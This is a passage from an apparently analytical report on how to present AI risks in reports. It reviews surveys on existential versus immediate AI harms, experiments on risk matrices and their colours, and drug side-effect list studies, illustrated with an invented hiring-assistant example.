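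Six of these seven numbers are positive, whereas they would be negative if existential headlines distracted people. The headlines did work as warnings about catastrophe, since they raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

The exception is perceived impact in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points. The third study did not replicate this fall. A rough calculation from its unadjusted p-value gives a range for the true effect from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. The two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance. Half the participants in the second study were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen harm of each type, whereas people in the third study rated all of them. Existential headlines might therefore slightly reduce the perceived impact of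 immediate harms for some people or some kinds of harm.

In the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, but expected both to have a similar impact if they occurred. Readers may therefore not share an author's view that catastrophic risks should come first because they are more severe.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. The results support that cautious wording. But the survey asked everyone directly about immediate harms, which may have reminded people of problems they would otherwise have overlooked. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, so their ratings can't show how they would divide limited resources between them. Critics who worry about distraction often have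 such limits in mind. For example, a hospital's only safety engineer would have less time to check patient summaries if they also had to work on preventing a remote catastrophe.

These results are also hard to apply to a ranked report, because a headline about extinction does not mention bias, while a report that puts extinction first and bias ninth explicitly ranks bias as less important. The ranking could reduce concern about bias more than a headline would, since readers may take the low position as expert advice. It could also reduce concern less, since the report still describes bias and may suggest what to do about it. Readers of a report on a particular system also have a decision to make, such as whether to approve the system, which the people who read the headlines did not.

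### Which risks move the public to act

Campaigners, unlike report authors, want a message that leads people to do something. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 people in the US which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. It tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

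Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages out of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore came up about three times per person on average, next to different alternatives. This method forces people to make trade-offs, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

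These scores are relative, so they don't measure how many people a message would move. Existential risk would still have come last if all 18 messages had been highly persuasive and the other five themes slightly more so. The test also measured what people found compelling, not whether they would take an action such as signing a petition. Findings from separate focus groups fit poorly with the idea that jobs are the most mobilising theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

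Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One message, about a person whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real, lowered the mental health average. Without it, people would have chosen the theme's other messages as best about as often as worst. Different wording might also have changed the score for existential risk.

The researchers come from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want their work to build public pressure for AI regulation. They take existential risk seriously, but argue that campaigns should start with everyday harms and use them to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They present the message test as support for that argument, so an independent team should repeat it with its own messages.

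Even if the result holds, it is a poor guide to ordering the risks in a report. A message can persuade people because the harm feels familiar, regardless of how likely or severe it is. An author who ranked risks by how strongly they mobilise people would probably put job losses first, even if the system being assessed didn't threaten any jobs.

### Perceived risk and acceptance

Whether people accept an AI system depends on what they think of its benefits as well as its risks. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and education. They all read the same story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI for legal advice. When the two can't agree, they go to court, where another AI mediates without a human judge.

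Participants described the risks and benefits they saw, then rated their agreement that the benefits outweighed the risks. The average was 3.29 out of 5 for legal advice and 3.28 for mediation, slightly favoring the benefits. For legal advice, participants' answers included 17 kinds of risk and eight kinds of benefit, so people evidently did not base their ratings only on the number of each. Many of the risks came up rarely, while a few benefits, such as help with documents and saving time, came up often.

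The strongest predictor of acceptance was how fair, unbiased and trustworthy people thought AI recommendations were. For each extra point on that five-point scale, acceptance was about 0.27 points higher for legal advice and 0.31 points higher for mediation, after the researchers accounted for age, education, politics and several other factors. People's knowledge of AI and how often they used it made no significant difference. All the factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in acceptance.

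Kieslich and colleagues also cite studies in which people who saw more risk in AI were more reluctant to adopt it and more in favour of strict regulation. These correlations do not show that a company could win more approval with a report that makes risks look smaller, or that a regulator could make buyers more careful with more alarming grades. Someone who dislikes AI in general may both see more risk in a legal chatbot and refuse to use it, and a new report might change neither. Using a chatbot can also affect how people judge its risks, as when those who already rely on one persuade themselves that it is fair. Because everyone in the German survey read the same story, the results can't show what a different presentation would have done.

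Some participants would accept AI only with human oversight. One wanted lawyers "sitting in the background", like a hospital approving an AI system only if a doctor checks each summary. A single scale from "risks outweigh benefits" to "benefits outweigh risks" doesn't capture this conditional acceptance well.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to showing an effect on acceptance because they assigned the risk cards at random. They asked people how comfortable they would be using a chatbot or an ordinary web search for five kinds of health task. The cards shifted people's preference away from chatbots by 0.29 standard deviations for medical questions and 0.30 for help living with a condition. For emotional companionship, the shift was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance, and people still preferred chatbots. The same risk information can therefore lower people's trust in AI overall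 but leave them willing to use it for a particular purpose.

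## Experiments on risk matrices and their colours

Researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of presentation with risk matrices than with AI reports, because they showed people the same flood risks in different formats. AI reports sometimes use a similar grid. Better numbers on the axes helped people compare risks far more than the grid itself did, and colour seems to have biased some of their choices. The way a matrix scores hazards can also rank them wrongly, even if people read it correctly.

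### How a matrix is built and scored

NPSA's *Model matrix* (2026) is a template for organisations in Britain's National Health Service. A manager describes a risk by the harm it might cause and grades that harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), using examples for eight areas such as patient safety and finance. A death or a legal claim of more than £1 million is catastrophic. The manager then grades the likelihood of that harm from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and multiplies the two numbers. A score of 1 to 3 means a low risk, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme.

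The employer could place the invented hiring assistant's four hazards in a matrix of this kind. Suppose it divides likelihood at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, as the UK's risk register does, and severity at 100, 500, 2,500 and 12,500 units. Most bands then cover values about five times as large as those in the band below.

| Hazard | Likelihood grade | Severity grade | Score | NPSA's grade | Expected harm |
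|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B. Data leak | 3 | 4 | 12 | High | 250 |
| A. Biased rejections | 5 | 2 | 10 | High | 180 |
| D. Network shutdown | 2 | 5 | 10 | High | 200 |
| C. Invented details | 5 | 1 | 5 | Moderate | 49.5 |

This result is reasonable. The data leak comes first, as it does when the risks are ranked by expected harm, and invented details come last. Biased rejections and the network shutdown tie, which is consistent with their similar expected harms.

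### When the scores mislead

If a network shutdown did ten times as much harm, its expected harm would rise from 200 to 2,000, eight times that of the data leak. But its score would stay at 10, because it was already in the top severity band, and the data leak would still rank first with 12.

This example shows range compression, in which very different risks receive the same rating, and reversed ranking, in which the smaller risk receives the higher rating. Both are among the faults that Cox (2008) described in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*

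Range compression could be severe for AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage the risks of general-purpose AI, includes an example risk matrix whose top severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage. An accident that killed one person and a pandemic that killed a million would therefore get the same severity rating. The lowest likelihood level covers everything below 1%, so it would group a 1 in 200 chance with a 1 in 200 million chance.

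Extra bands at the ends of the scales would help, but hazards within a single cell can still differ a lot. The data leak's cell covers probabilities from 1% to 5% and harms from 2,500 to 12,500 units, so its expected harm ranges from 25 to 625 units. The ranges of neighbouring cells overlap heavily. According to Cox, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

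Multiplying the grades also distorts the ranking by scoring rare disasters too low. A 2% chance of 1,500 units of harm gets 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which makes a score of 9 ("high"). A 0.1% chance of 30,000 units gets 1 and 5, which makes a score of 5 ("moderate"). Yet both have an expected harm of 30 units. An author who uses such scores could therefore play down catastrophic risks without meaning to.

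Adding the grades would work better here. Biased rejections, the data leak and the shutdown would each get 7, and invented details would get 6. One step represents a factor of about five, so these totals match the expected harms of 180 to 250 for the first three and about 50 for the fourth. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects to both adding and multiplying grades because they show only order. That objection is right for most scales, and adding works in this example only because the bands grow by the same factor on both axes.

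Krisper also retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably count as frequent, but the small spills would count as negligible and get a medium rating, while the large one would get a high rating. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

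### Worse than a coin toss?

Cox's most serious criticism is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the proof, which uses a four-cell matrix. A hazard low on both scales is rated "low", one high on both is rated "high", and the rest are rated "medium".

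Suppose a matrix's likelihood and severity scales both run from 0 to 1 with a dividing line at 0.5, and each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 is rated "low", and one with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is rated "medium". But the first is the larger risk, because its likelihood times its severity is 0.14, compared with 0.035 for the second. Under these assumptions, hazards in the "low" cell are always riskier than those in the "medium" cells, so someone who used the ratings to pick the larger risk from such a pair would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing by coin toss.

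Real hazards don't follow such a neat rule, but the severe ones are often rarer, as with the hiring assistant. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that a blood transfusion can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81). They found strong range compression, since the risks rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones. They found a reversed ranking only after generating extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated two of these "medium", with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while it rated a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 "low". So the fault can occur with realistic numbers, but 12 infections are too few to show how often.

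Cox counts it as a further weakness that people can disagree about which cell a hazard belongs in. Suppose two hospital managers both grade a missed allergy as catastrophic because it could kill. One thinks of a single patient, who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm in a year, and grades the likelihood as "rare", for a score of 5. The other expects about four injuries a year across 200,000 summaries and chooses "almost certain", for a score of 25. The second manager has also mistakenly combined the likelihood of an injury with the severity of a death, and readers could not tell this from the finished matrix.

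### The case for using a matrix anyway

Defenders of the matrix mostly accept these faults but see it as an aid to discussion. The consultant Talbot (2018) considers matrices very effective for getting timely results in a facilitated risk workshop, though he warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices because they think building one can lead staff to consider what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, provided that the result is only one input to the decision.

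This defence is plausible, because the two hospital managers would probably discover that they disagree when they try to choose a cell together. But Krisper notes that people may feel they have achieved something just by talking about risks, and finds little or no evidence that matrices improve decisions. A fair test would compare groups that discussed the same hazards with and without a matrix.

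The defence also suits some uses of a matrix better than others. NPSA instructs managers to use the ratings to set priorities and decide whether to accept a risk, which goes well beyond starting a discussion. Someone who reads a matrix in a published AI report usually took no part in the discussion behind it, and sees only where each hazard was placed unless the author explains why.

### A matrix compared with a paragraph of text

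*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on what readers get from a finished matrix. The experiments included a total of 2,699 people in the UK, recruited to match the population by age and sex. Both used hypothetical flood risks, called "risk A" and "risk B", with the same five likelihood bands as in the hiring example.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix with larger cells for more serious risks, or a short paragraph of text. They answered eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required them to compare risks, such as which of two flood schemes had reduced a risk's likelihood more. To answer correctly, people had to realise that the bands were unequal,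 so a drop from the fourth likelihood band to the third lowers the probability far more than a drop from the second to the first.

Participants did well on the basic questions but got fewer than half of the comparisons right. They averaged 7.60 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.21 with the text, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Only the logarithmic matrix, at 7.75, did significantly better than text (p = 0.038), and that result would not remain significant after a strict correction for comparing three formats with text.

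The researchers designed the experiment to detect even small differences, so a standard matrix probably has no large advantage over text when there are only one or two risks. A matrix might help more with twelve hazards, because a paragraph describing them all would be much harder to follow.

### Better numbers on the axes

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested a simpler change. Half the participants saw the bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. They also varied the format and put the explanation of the bands either in a separate key or directly on the axes (or, for the text version, in the sentences). These are the average comparison scores out of 18:

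| Labels | Explanation of the bands | Standard matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | On the axes or in the text | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | On the axes or in the text | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Across all formats, the new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, or by about 0.7 standard deviations. Part of the gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people with the new labels could answer by reading the axis. But when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out, the effect was only somewhat smaller.

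The labels made far more difference than the grid. With the new labels and a separate key, people who read a paragraph scored at least as well as those who saw a matrix. Text did worse when the explanation was in the sentences, perhaps because it made them long and dense. That version also left out part of the scales, so the comparison is less fair. On a combined score that included the basic questions, people did better with either matrix than with text, so the grid may still have helped a little.

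*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that people gave 7 correct answers out of 18 when using an ordinary matrix and 11 when using a redesigned one. The redesign combined the new labels with larger cells for larger risks. The table suggests that the labels account for most of the improvement, since people scored 10.86 with a standard matrix that had the new labels and the explanation on its axes.

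The UK government has used the larger cells but not the labels. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes a matrix whose boxes grow to reflect a logarithmic scale of impact, but whose scores still run from 1 to 5. The matrix in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) also has grades from 1 to 5, with the percentage bands printed beside them. In the experiment, percentages on the axis did not make up for the simpler labels.

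More participants preferred the labels 1 to 5 (42%) than the new labels (35%), although the new labels helped them more. A company that tested only its readers' preferences could therefore pick the worse version. People who already knew risk matrices did comparatively well with the standard design, so a company might want to give experienced staff some practice before changing a familiar format. Even with the best version, participants got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong.

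### Reducing severity or likelihood

Sutherland and colleagues also asked whether a local government should spend money on making a flood less harmful or less likely. Both options cost the same and moved the risk by one cell on the matrix. If each band is five times the one below, they reduce expected harm by about the same amount, so neither answer is a mistake.

In the first experiment, people chose to reduce the harm about 55% of the time. This preference is small, but with so many participants it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It did not depend on the format in either experiment. Readers may therefore lean slightly towards severity before an author has ranked anything, at least for floods. However, participants were choosing which part of a single risk to reduce, and they might answer differently if they had to choose between a rare disaster and a common nuisance.

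### Colour and the pull of a boundary

Many risk matrices use green for low risks and red for high ones, but Sutherland and colleagues did not test colour. Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet describes separate studies that found a "boundary-crossing effect", in which people's decisions were biased towards moving risks from one colour to another.

Suppose the employer using the hiring assistant can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. Encryption would cut the probability of a data leak from 4% to 0.9% and its risk score from 12 to 8. Both scores are "high", so the colour would stay the same. Manual checks would cut the probability of invented details from 99% to 4% and the risk score from 5 to 3, which would change the rating from "moderate" to "low" and turn the cell green. A manager who wanted a green cell would choose the checks, even though encryption would reduce expected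 harm by about 194 units and the checks by only about 48.

The researchers looked for this effect in two randomised studies with two kinds of measure. In a forced choice, people must pick one option, which shows which option they prefer but not how strongly. In a willingness-to-pay question, people state how much money they would pay for a reduction in risk, so researchers can see whether they value a reduction more when it crosses a colour boundary. The studies covered matrices with one colour per cell and matrices with cells split between colours.

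The results gave preliminary support to the idea that colour influences decisions. The effect was stronger among people who were good with numbers, or appeared only among them. Sutherland and Protopopescu point out that such people are especially likely to use risk matrices, which makes the finding worrying. They recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

A manager can have a practical reason to prefer a measure that changes a hazard's colour, even if another measure would prevent more harm. NPSA tells managers to use the colour bands when they decide whether to accept a risk, so a hazard that moves from red to amber may need less senior approval or fewer safeguards. In that case, both the organisation's rules and the colours are at fault. Removing the colours might achieve little if the words "high" and "moderate" remained, because they would still mark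 the boundary.

The shade of a colour may also matter. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) reports evidence that people read darker areas of a map as riskier. It follows up an earlier study in which people underestimated wildfire risk when the map showed risk levels by transparency. A pale cell in a heatmap like RiskRAG's could also lead readers to underestimate a risk, but a wildfire map is quite different from a list of AI hazards, so designers would need to test this.

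### From floods to AI

The arithmetic faults come from the scoring method, so they apply to AI reports too. Better axis labels probably also help in AI reports when the author knows how much the bands differ. If an expert panel has only sorted hazards into "low", "medium" and "high", labels of 1, 25 and 625 would imply ratios that nobody had estimated. Sutherland and colleagues themselves warn that such numbers could make a rough assessment look more precise than it is.

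Likelihood is the harder problem for writers of AI reports, who often cannot assign a risk to a definite band. Flood experts can use records of past floods, and the participants were given a band for each risk. If the hiring team's estimates for its two rarest hazards could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the data leak could score anything from 8 to 20 and the network shutdown anything from 5 to 15. A single dot for each hazard would hide this uncertainty. The graphical method in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, by Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, uses two-dimensional intervals instead, so a hazard can cover a range of likelihoods and severities.

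The experiments were also much simpler than a real report. Participants compared one or two unnamed risks, while a RiskRAG report can list 20 or more. With that many risks, several would share a cell, and readers might look only at the reddest corner. Most participants had little experience with matrices, and none had to decide whether to use an AI system. A hospital manager could understand every cell and still not know whether the benefits justified the risks, because a matrix doesn't show benefits.

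An author who can't defend a likelihood band for a hazard may do better to leave the hazard off the matrix and describe it separately. The UK's risk register does this with AI, but according to the 2026 guide, officials must also show how AI interacts with the sudden events on the matrix, such as cyberattacks. A hospital could similarly ask how the AI system changes the likelihood of medication errors, for which it already has records.

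## Experiments on drug side-effect lists: order, emphasis and length

Most AI reports present hazards as a list, and some of the best evidence on how people read lists of harms comes from medicine. A drug can have dozens of side effects, from dry mouth to liver failure, and regulators have to decide which ones companies must mention and in what order. In several experiments, adding minor side effects to a list of serious ones made a drug seem less dangerous. Making the serious ones stand out seems to prevent this, but there is little evidence that listing them first does.

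### Serious first or frequent first?

The UK regulator asks companies, in its *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets*, to list side effects "by seriousness and then by frequency". Companies using an older European Medicines Agency (EMA) template for a drug's official product summary instead group side effects by frequency, in bands such as "common" and "rare", and put the most serious first within each band. The orders may differ because patients need to recognise an emergency, while doctors also want to know what to expect in most patients.

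Both rules use a second criterion to order harms that tie on the first, which could also help people writing AI reports. For example, the hiring assistant's two most likely hazards, invented details and biased rejections, both fall in the top likelihood band of the UK risk register. If the employer listed hazards from the most likely band to the least, and by severity within each band, biased rejections would come first because they are more harmful, and a rare network shutdown would still come last.

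In the US, where companies can advertise prescription drugs directly to the public, much of the debate about side-effect lists is about length. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Serious and Actionable Risks, Plus Disclosure* (2017), broadcast advertisements that made claims about a drug had to include its major side effects and the main reasons some people should not take it. The agency described concerns that a long statement might be hard to understand, play down the important risks or frighten people out of taking a drug they need, and that a short one might leave out important information.

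Length is a concern in Europe too. The pharmaceutical industry group IATF (2025), commenting on a revised leaflet template, called for a later revision to shorten leaflets further. The EU medicines directive's rules on *Labelling and Package Leaflet* already require companies to consult patients about their leaflets and to reflect the results in them, so that each leaflet is "legible, clear and easy to use".

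### Argument dilution

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested whether minor side effects make serious ones seem less alarming. They ran six experiments with 3,059 people in the US. In each, some participants saw or heard only a drug's serious side effects, and others got the same list with a few minor ones added. Participants then rated how severe the side effects were, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

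The first experiment used a real 78-second radio-style advertisement for the depression drug Cymbalta. For half the participants, the researchers cut three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the shorter version rated the side effects as more severe. The table shows the results for the five experiments that Sivanathan and Kakkar describe in detail.

| Drug and format | People | Severity, serious only | Severity, serious and minor | Difference in standard deviations |
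|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (invented), short text | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

Across all six experiments, the average difference was small, at 0.285 standard deviations (95% interval 0.203 to 0.366). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw only serious side effects would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the lists made no difference.

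People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement rated the drug's side effects as less severe than people who heard the shorter one did, even though they remembered slightly more of the serious side effects (3.18 versus 2.78). Forgetting therefore doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings.

A participant could also give a lower rating without making a mistake. The question "how serious are the drug's side effects?" can reasonably mean how serious they are on average, and adding dry mouth lowers the average. But in four of the experiments, participants also rated the overall risk of using the drug, and those ratings fell by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. Extra side effects can't make a drug safer, so this is better evidence of an error. Some participants might still have had a sensible reason, such as assuming that a list with only serious side effects was incomplete.

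### How averaging could cause it

Sivanathan and Kakkar think that people average the side effects when they should be adding them up. Suppose a reader gives each of Xylopinol's four serious side effects a severity of 6 and each of its two minor ones a severity of 1. The total rises from 24 to 26 when the minor ones are added, but the average falls:

Serious only: (6 + 6 + 6 + 6) ÷ 4 = 6

Serious and minor: (6 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 4.3

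The actual drop was only about a third of a point, so people evidently didn't weight every side effect equally. If they considered a headache or dry mouth a 2, the Xylopinol ratings would fit an average that gave each minor side effect about a fifth of the weight of a serious one.

Khan and Kupor (2017) explain the effect differently. In their experiments, reported in *Risk (Mis)Perception*, a drug that might cause seizures seemed less threatening when it might also cause congestion and fatigue. According to Chipman's (2014) article for Stanford's business school, they argue that people assume big outcomes are rarer than small ones, so a small harm placed next to a big one makes the big one seem less likely. In one of the experiments, people would pay more for travel insurance that covered only serious injury than for insurance that also covered colds and flu.

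The two explanations suggest different remedies for an AI report. If readers average the hazards together, the author should separate minor hazards from serious ones. If minor hazards make a serious one seem less likely, clearly stating the serious one's likelihood might be enough, though an author often doesn't know it.

### Order and emphasis

Averaging gives the same answer in any order, so if the first explanation is right, moving the serious side effects to the top shouldn't help. Sivanathan and Kakkar tested this in a separate experiment with about 200 people. The average severity rating was 5.62 when the minor side effects came first and 5.72 when they came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

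Order may still matter. With so few participants, the true effect of putting serious side effects first could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A rise of 0.4 would be enough to cancel the dilution in the Xylopinol experiment. Participants also had only one short list to read. A hospital manager with a 200-page system card may stop after the summary, and then the order determines which hazards the manager sees. Mulero (2018), in *FDA to Study Drug Risk Information in DTC Print Ads*, reported a similar concern at the FDA, that people might be more likely to read risks on an advertisement's main page than in the separate summary.

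Emphasis had a clearer effect. In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group of 204 people saw all six side effects, with the four serious ones in large, bold red type and the two minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as the 5.85 from people who saw only the serious side effects, and higher than the 5.52 from people who saw the plain full list (p = 0.002).

Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that the emphasis led people to give the serious side effects more weight. That may be right, but red type could also make any list look more alarming. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a fourth group that saw only the serious side effects, in red. If the red type raised that group's ratings too, it would be adding alarm, not just preventing dilution. The emphasised version also changed the type's size, weight and colour together, so it isn't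 clear whether bold type alone would work.

Emphasis may have less effect on memory. In *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, participants recalled more of an acid reflux drug's risks when its website displayed them more prominently, but the difference was only 0.14 standard deviations and barely significant (p = 0.046).

### Did people want the drug more?

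For a company or regulator, it matters whether dilution changes what people do. Sivanathan and Kakkar asked participants how likely they would be to buy the drug, how effective they thought it was and what price it should have, and combined the answers into a score for attractiveness. Adding minor side effects had no significant direct effect on this score. The researchers found only an indirect effect, which they calculated by multiplying two links:

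1. Adding minor side effects lowered judged severity.
2. People who judged the side effects less severe found the drug more attractive.

In the Cymbalta experiment, the first link was 0.19 points and the product of the two links was 0.06, so the second link must have been about 0.3 per point of severity.

The evidence for the first link is strong, because the researchers assigned people to the lists at random. The evidence for the second is weaker, because they did not assign the severity ratings. Someone who distrusts drug companies may rate the side effects as severe and also dislike the drug, without either opinion causing the other. If so, lowering that person's severity rating would not make them want the drug. An indirect effect can also appear when the groups' average ratings of the drug's attractiveness hardly differ, as happened here.

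*How Drug Company Ads Downplay Risks*, the researchers' popular article in Scientific American, says that the lower severity ratings led people to prefer the drug and be willing to pay more for it. The experiments don't support such a firm claim, and nobody in them had to buy or take anything.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

A related set of experiments provides better evidence about intentions. *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making* (Mourali and Yang, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,152 people, in which the added side effect was unlikely rather than mild. In one experiment, described in more detail in Mourali and Yang's *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, some participants were told that a drug had a 30% chance of causing abdominal cramps. Others were told that it also had a 1% chance of causing blurry vision. If the two side effects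 are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 30.7%, so the drug with both side effects is slightly riskier, but people judged it less risky.

Across the studies, people were also more likely to say they would take the riskier drug. Mourali told the University of Calgary (2022) that being good with numbers did not seem to protect against the error. But the effect disappeared when one side effect was extremely likely, when the task made people rely on the exact probabilities, and when a graph such as a stacked bar showed that the risks add up. An AI report could use such a graph for expected harm, but only if the author had real quantities to stack.

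This broadly supports Sivanathan and Kakkar's finding, but it isn't a direct repeat of their drug experiments, and no independent team appears to have done one. A large attempt to repeat an older form of dilution failed. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) asked 796 people to predict students' grades from useful information, either alone or with irrelevant details, such as that a student described himself as cheerful. The irrelevant details did not make the predictions less extreme. This doesn't contradict the drug experiments, because dry mouth is a real harm rather than an irrelevant detail, but it weakens the idea that people average whatever they are given.

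A longer list can also make something seem more dangerous. *One Too Many?* describes an experiment in which people had to choose between two routes across a minefield. One had five mines, each with a 20% chance of exploding, and the other had ten, each with a 10% chance. People preferred the route with five mines, although the other was slightly safer, with a 35% chance of getting through compared with 33%. The ten mines were all alike, whereas the side effects differed greatly in severity or probability. So adding six hazards to a list of six serious ones might worry readers more if the new hazards are also serious, but less if they are trivial.

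### Shorter lists of serious risks

If listing minor side effects dilutes the warning about serious ones, a regulator could let companies leave the minor ones out. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018) tested shorter lists in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, an experiment by the FDA and the research institute RTI. They recruited 500 people with depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol, and showed each person a television advertisement for a drug for their condition. The advertisement gave either the full list of risks or a shorter list of serious and actionable ones, with or without a statement that there were other risks. Actionable risks are ones a patient can do something about, for example by calling a doctor when a symptom appears.

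| Group | Risks in the full list | Risks in the short list | Better recall of key risks with the short list | Better recognition of key risks with the short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 17 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Insomnia | 11 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| High cholesterol | 6 | 4 | Yes | No significant difference |

These details come from Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*. People in the depression and insomnia groups also recognised more of the drug's benefits after seeing the short list of risks.

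The recall results seem to conflict with the Cymbalta experiment, in which people remembered more of the serious side effects from the full version. But the Cymbalta experiment removed only three items, while FDA's removed up to nine, and nine extra items probably strain memory much more than three do. Participants in the FDA study also had the condition that the drug treats, which may have given them more reason to listen.

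The evidence on dilution is weaker. List length significantly affected perceived severity only in the depression group, whose list was cut the most. If readers average the risks, all three groups should rate severity higher with the short list, although the effect might have been too small to detect in the other two. The FDA's short lists also differed from Sivanathan and Kakkar's because the FDA researchers selected risks partly by whether a patient could act on them.

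Readers can mistake a short list for a complete one. Adding the statement about other risks did not reduce people's understanding of the advertisement, but recognition scores for the statement, corrected for guessing, were only 63% to 70%. Soon after the study, RAPS (2017), a professional organisation for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA was proposing to let companies use this format in broadcast advertisements.

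### The same facts in a table or in text

Writers can also change the layout without removing any items. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) compared a "fact box", a small table of benefits and harms, with paragraphs that gave the same information. A journal had approved the hypotheses and analysis before the main study began, so the researchers could not pick the analysis that gave the best result.

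The 2,305 participants, who matched the UK population on several characteristics, read about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. The ear infection table showed, for example, that 4 in 100 children had a ruptured eardrum without antibiotics, compared with 1 in 100 with them, while 19 in 100 had side effects such as vomiting or a rash without antibiotics, compared with 26 in 100 with them. Participants could look at the information while they answered 12 questions, and they also said whether they would recommend the treatment to a relative.

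| Result | Fact box | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the information available | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Correct answers from memory, about six weeks later | 29.8% | 27.7% |
| Would recommend the treatment | 63.4% | 61.3% |

The table improved understanding by 0.39 standard deviations, and the benefit was similar across education levels. It made little difference to memory. Recommendations did not differ significantly between formats, and any true difference at that point was probably no more than about six percentage points. Recommendations depended far more on the treatment than on the format, with 81% of people recommending the flu vaccine and 45% the antibiotics.

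Six weeks later, before seeing the information again, 65.4% of the fact-box group and 58.5% of the text group recommended treatment. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but more than a quarter of the participants had dropped out. In the researchers' planned test, format had no significant effect on how individual decisions had changed (p = 0.12).

A hospital that put its AI system's benefits and hazards in a table could therefore expect managers to understand them better, but not necessarily to decide differently. Unchanged decisions need not mean the table failed. Brick and colleagues chose to study treatments with no clear best option, so a format that pushed people towards one answer might have been worse.

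### Applying this to AI reports

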